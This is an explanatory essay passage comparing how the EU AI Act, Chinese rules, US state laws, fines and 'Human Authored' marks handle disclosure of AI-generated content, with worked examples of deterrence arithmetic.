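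A city councilor who writes her own newsletter and has a chatbot correct the grammar harms nobody, but she may lose trust if she mentions it. People in Schilke and Reimann's experiments lost trust when they disclosed using AI, even if it had only proofread their work. In the consultants' foundation's test, the notice that lowered approval even of an ad made without AI used the least descriptive wording that existing state laws required, according to Campaigns & Elections. Wording that vague could cover both forgery and grammar correction, so voters can't tell which one it refers to.

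### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does treat the forger and the councilor differently. It sets separate duties for providers, which make AI systems available, and deployers, which use them professionally. It does not require people who use AI privately to label what they make. Most of the article took effect on August 2, 2026.

In the EU, chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. A European company therefore could not copy the sales calls in which Luo and colleagues' chatbot identified itself late and lost fewer customers. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

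Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in most files. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) do not need one. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add marks. By February 2, 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that readers do not have to try each company's tool.

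Deployers have to tell the audience directly in two situations. The first is when the content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as images, audio or video made or altered with AI that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers have to label deepfakes even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the label must appear by the time people first see or hear the content, so a label only in the end credits is not enough. Art and satire still need a disclosure, but one that does not spoil the work.

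The other is text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The deployer can omit the label if a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so a spell-check does not count. The councilor needs no label, since she wrote the newsletter herself and the chatbot only corrected it. Grammar correction and minor polishing are also exempt from the marking rule, but summaries and substantial rewriting are not.

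This exception gives editors a reason to check AI drafts, which an ordinary AI label does not. A site like Quartz, where one AI-assisted writer produced more than 50 stories a day, would struggle to qualify, since an eight-hour day would leave less than ten minutes to write and check each story. But the exception doesn't help readers who object to AI itself, because a publisher can run a carefully checked AI article without telling them it used AI.

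Article 50 also leaves out much of the AI use in the table, since deployers don't have to label novels, product descriptions or private correspondence. It requires disclosure but doesn't limit what people do with AI, so a campaign can comply by labeling its forged video. Gallegos and colleagues found that labeled messages persuade people about as well as unlabeled ones, so a label may do little to protect the opponent. That would take a ban on such forgeries or a right to sue for damages.

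### Who enforces it

National authorities do most of the enforcement against deployers. Under the Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €500,000 would face a fine of at most €15,000.

Several countries were slow to set up an enforcer. Member states had to name a contact point for supervision by August 2, 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor four days after Article 50 took effect.

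By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code of practice, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Many of the deployers that signed are advertising agencies, consultancies and small technology firms, and none is a political party. Signatories promise to comply, but the number of signatories does not show how many deepfakes now carry a label. Organizations that do not sign must still obey the law and must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

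The platforms that Indicator tested had also promised to label AI content but missed much of it, which is a reason for caution. European law may improve on that, because more files would carry marks that platforms can detect. But people who want to avoid labels could also learn from it which marks to remove, as happened on the art platform that Du and colleagues studied.

### China and the United States

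China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Choi and colleagues note that its rules call for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones in the file's data. Platforms must also look for unlabeled AI content. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI if the platform finds other signs. These checks increase the chance of exposure more directly than Article 50, which relies on the makers and users of AI. But "suspected" is an accusation that a human artist may be unable to disprove. The rules set no fines and leave punishment to regulators acting under other laws.

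The United States has no comparable national rule, and most regulation comes from the states. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on consumer reviews covers fake reviews written with AI, but Choi and colleagues point out that it does not create a general duty to label AI content.

By the end of 2025, more than half of the states had passed laws on election deepfakes. Most require a disclaimer, and a few prohibit certain deepfakes near an election. Texas, where Paxton's campaign attributed invented words to Talarico, made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law does not cover videos published earlier in the campaign.

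Courts have limited what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label the deepfakes, and he found that it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted deceptive AI content about candidates, and he held that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. One plaintiff had made a video parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, and the label the second law required would have filled the whole screen.

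Rules for businesses are narrower. Since 2019, California has prohibited using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. The law does not cover phone calls like the ones Luo and colleagues studied. In December 2025, New York enacted a law that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated figures that look like human actors. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. A large advertiser might prefer to pay the penalty if it expected a label to reduce its clicks by a fifth.

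Most of the AI videos that the Wesleyan Media Project found in the 2026 elections carried no disclosure, which suggests that many campaigns had little fear of state laws. Not all of these videos broke a law, because the rules differ from state to state, but Oregon did investigate Lockwood.

### The case for leaving it to audiences

Supporters of reputational penalties can point to their speed. Hachette canceled *Shy Girl* a day after The New York Times approached the publisher, and Ars Technica retracted its article within two days, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and Article 50 did not apply until 2026. Readers can also penalize AI use without inspectors or courts, and they can change their minds about AI faster than a parliament can amend a legal definition.

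Audiences also have no power to censor. A reader who cancels a subscription in anger can be as unfair as a government, but she cannot stop anyone else from reading the newspaper. A government that decides which political videos are deceptive might rule against its critics, and even a labeling rule can ruin a joke, as the California case showed. China's hidden labels must include the AI provider's name or code and a number for the content, which could help the authorities trace a post they dislike.

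Badly designed labels can also do harm. After their experiment on the car website, Choi and colleagues conclude that blanket mandates may backfire. They suggest letting companies vary the timing and wording of disclosures, for example by saying that AI generated a summary and a human editor curated it. But companies that can choose when to disclose will probably choose the moment that loses them the fewest sales.

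### The case for law

The opposing argument is that audiences cannot penalize AI use they don't know about, and newspapers and members of parliament seldom disclose theirs. Audiences also penalize people who do disclose it. A freelancer who discloses loses trust that her competitors keep by saying nothing, and no client can fix that alone.

Kickstarter provides the best evidence that law and reputation can work together. Before the site required disclosure, AI-related projects raised more than similar projects, and afterward they raised less. Backers had probably disliked AI all along, but could not act on it until creators had to disclose which projects used it. Kickstarter is a private company, so disclosure can be compulsory without a government. But a platform that earns commission on AI work may lose interest in enforcing such a rule, and no platform controls political ads or newspapers.

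Compulsory disclosure removes the disadvantage of being honest about AI use only if most people comply. If only conscientious people comply, they are penalized for disclosing, while dishonest competitors benefit because buyers assume that unlabeled work is human. This is a serious objection to a law without an enforcer, and the objection still applies in several European countries.

Whether reputation can replace law depends largely on who is harmed. A buyer who gets a poor product has reason to punish the seller and can do so, and may need disclosure laws only to learn that AI was involved. Someone whose face appears in a forged video needs legal penalties as well as disclosure. Voters may come to agree, since some of Jungherr and colleagues' participants became more supportive of halting AI after reading about deception.

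### Fines for concealment

A fine for concealment makes hiding AI use more expensive without adding to the cost of admitting it. If a company gains G by hiding its AI use, loses L in business when exposed, and has a chance p of exposure, a fine F deters it if

p × (L + F) > G, or F > G/p – L.

The table uses the company that saved $1,000 on a brochure and would lose $3,000 in business if exposed. The last column shows the fine needed if the victims were outsiders and customers did not care.

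| Chance of exposure | Fine needed if exposure costs $3,000 in business | Fine needed if customers do not care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $17,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $97,000 | $100,000 |

Reputation can replace much or all of the fine when exposure is likely, but if exposure is rare, the fine has to be very large whether or not customers care. Raising the chance of exposure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 3 would have the same effect as a $17,000 fine, which is a strong argument for the EU's marking rules.

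Large fines also make mistakes more serious. Today, a writer might lose a contract because a detector wrongly flags her work as AI-generated. Under a law that relied on detectors, she could also be fined $97,000. An authority should therefore want better evidence before it fines anyone, such as a watermark, the company's own records or an employee's testimony. Requiring that evidence would protect innocent people, but it would also make it less likely that guilty ones are fined.

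### Labels that show how much AI did

The EU offers deployers three free, optional icons. "AI generated" is for content with no human-made elements apart from the prompt, and "AI modified" is for human work partly changed with AI. The third reads only "AI" and can link to more detail. Orrick reports that in user tests, people found the icons much clearer when they included the word "generated" or "modified."

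Labels like these could make the penalty fairer where audiences care how much of the work AI did, as Kickstarter backers and the participants in Altay and Gilardi's study did. A novelist might gain nothing from the milder label, because the fiction readers Raj and colleagues studied did not care how much AI was used.

The amount of AI in a work is a poor guide to the harm it does. If a campaign uses AI to replace one sentence of a real speech with a racist remark, the right icon is "AI modified." A fully synthetic video of a city skyline gets "AI generated," which sounds worse. A label meant to direct blame at harmful use would have to specify what AI changed, for example "the candidate did not say these words." Such labels are harder to standardize, but they would give voters the information they most need.

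### Marks for work made without AI

Creators could instead label human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors register a book, declare that a person wrote the text, and sign a license to use the mark. They may still use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The license makes a false claim a breach of contract, and readers can look up a book in a public database. But the scheme depends mainly on the author's word, and in Carnevale's experiment an employee gained nothing by saying he avoided AI.

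Audits could make the mark more credible. An auditor might ask for dated drafts or sketches, or watch an artist at work. Whether audits deter cheating would depend on how often auditors catch it.

Suppose a certified painter sells 20 pictures a year and earns $60 more for each than she would for openly AI-made ones, a total of $1,200. Painting by hand takes extra time worth $1,000, so she ends up $200 a year better off than if she used AI openly. If she used AI secretly, she would be $1,200 a year better off than with open use until the auditor caught her and took away the mark. At 5 percent interest, honesty pays better only if her chance of being caught is above one in four each year. To reach that rate, an auditor who recognized secret AI use in 80 percent of inspections would have to inspect nearly a third of all members each year.

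That would be expensive for painters who earn so little from the mark. It would be easier for a publisher, which could spread the cost of an audit over hundreds of books, and cheating would put its whole list at risk. Self-published writers would then have the most trouble proving that they work without AI, and if the mark became common, readers could become suspicious of every book without one.
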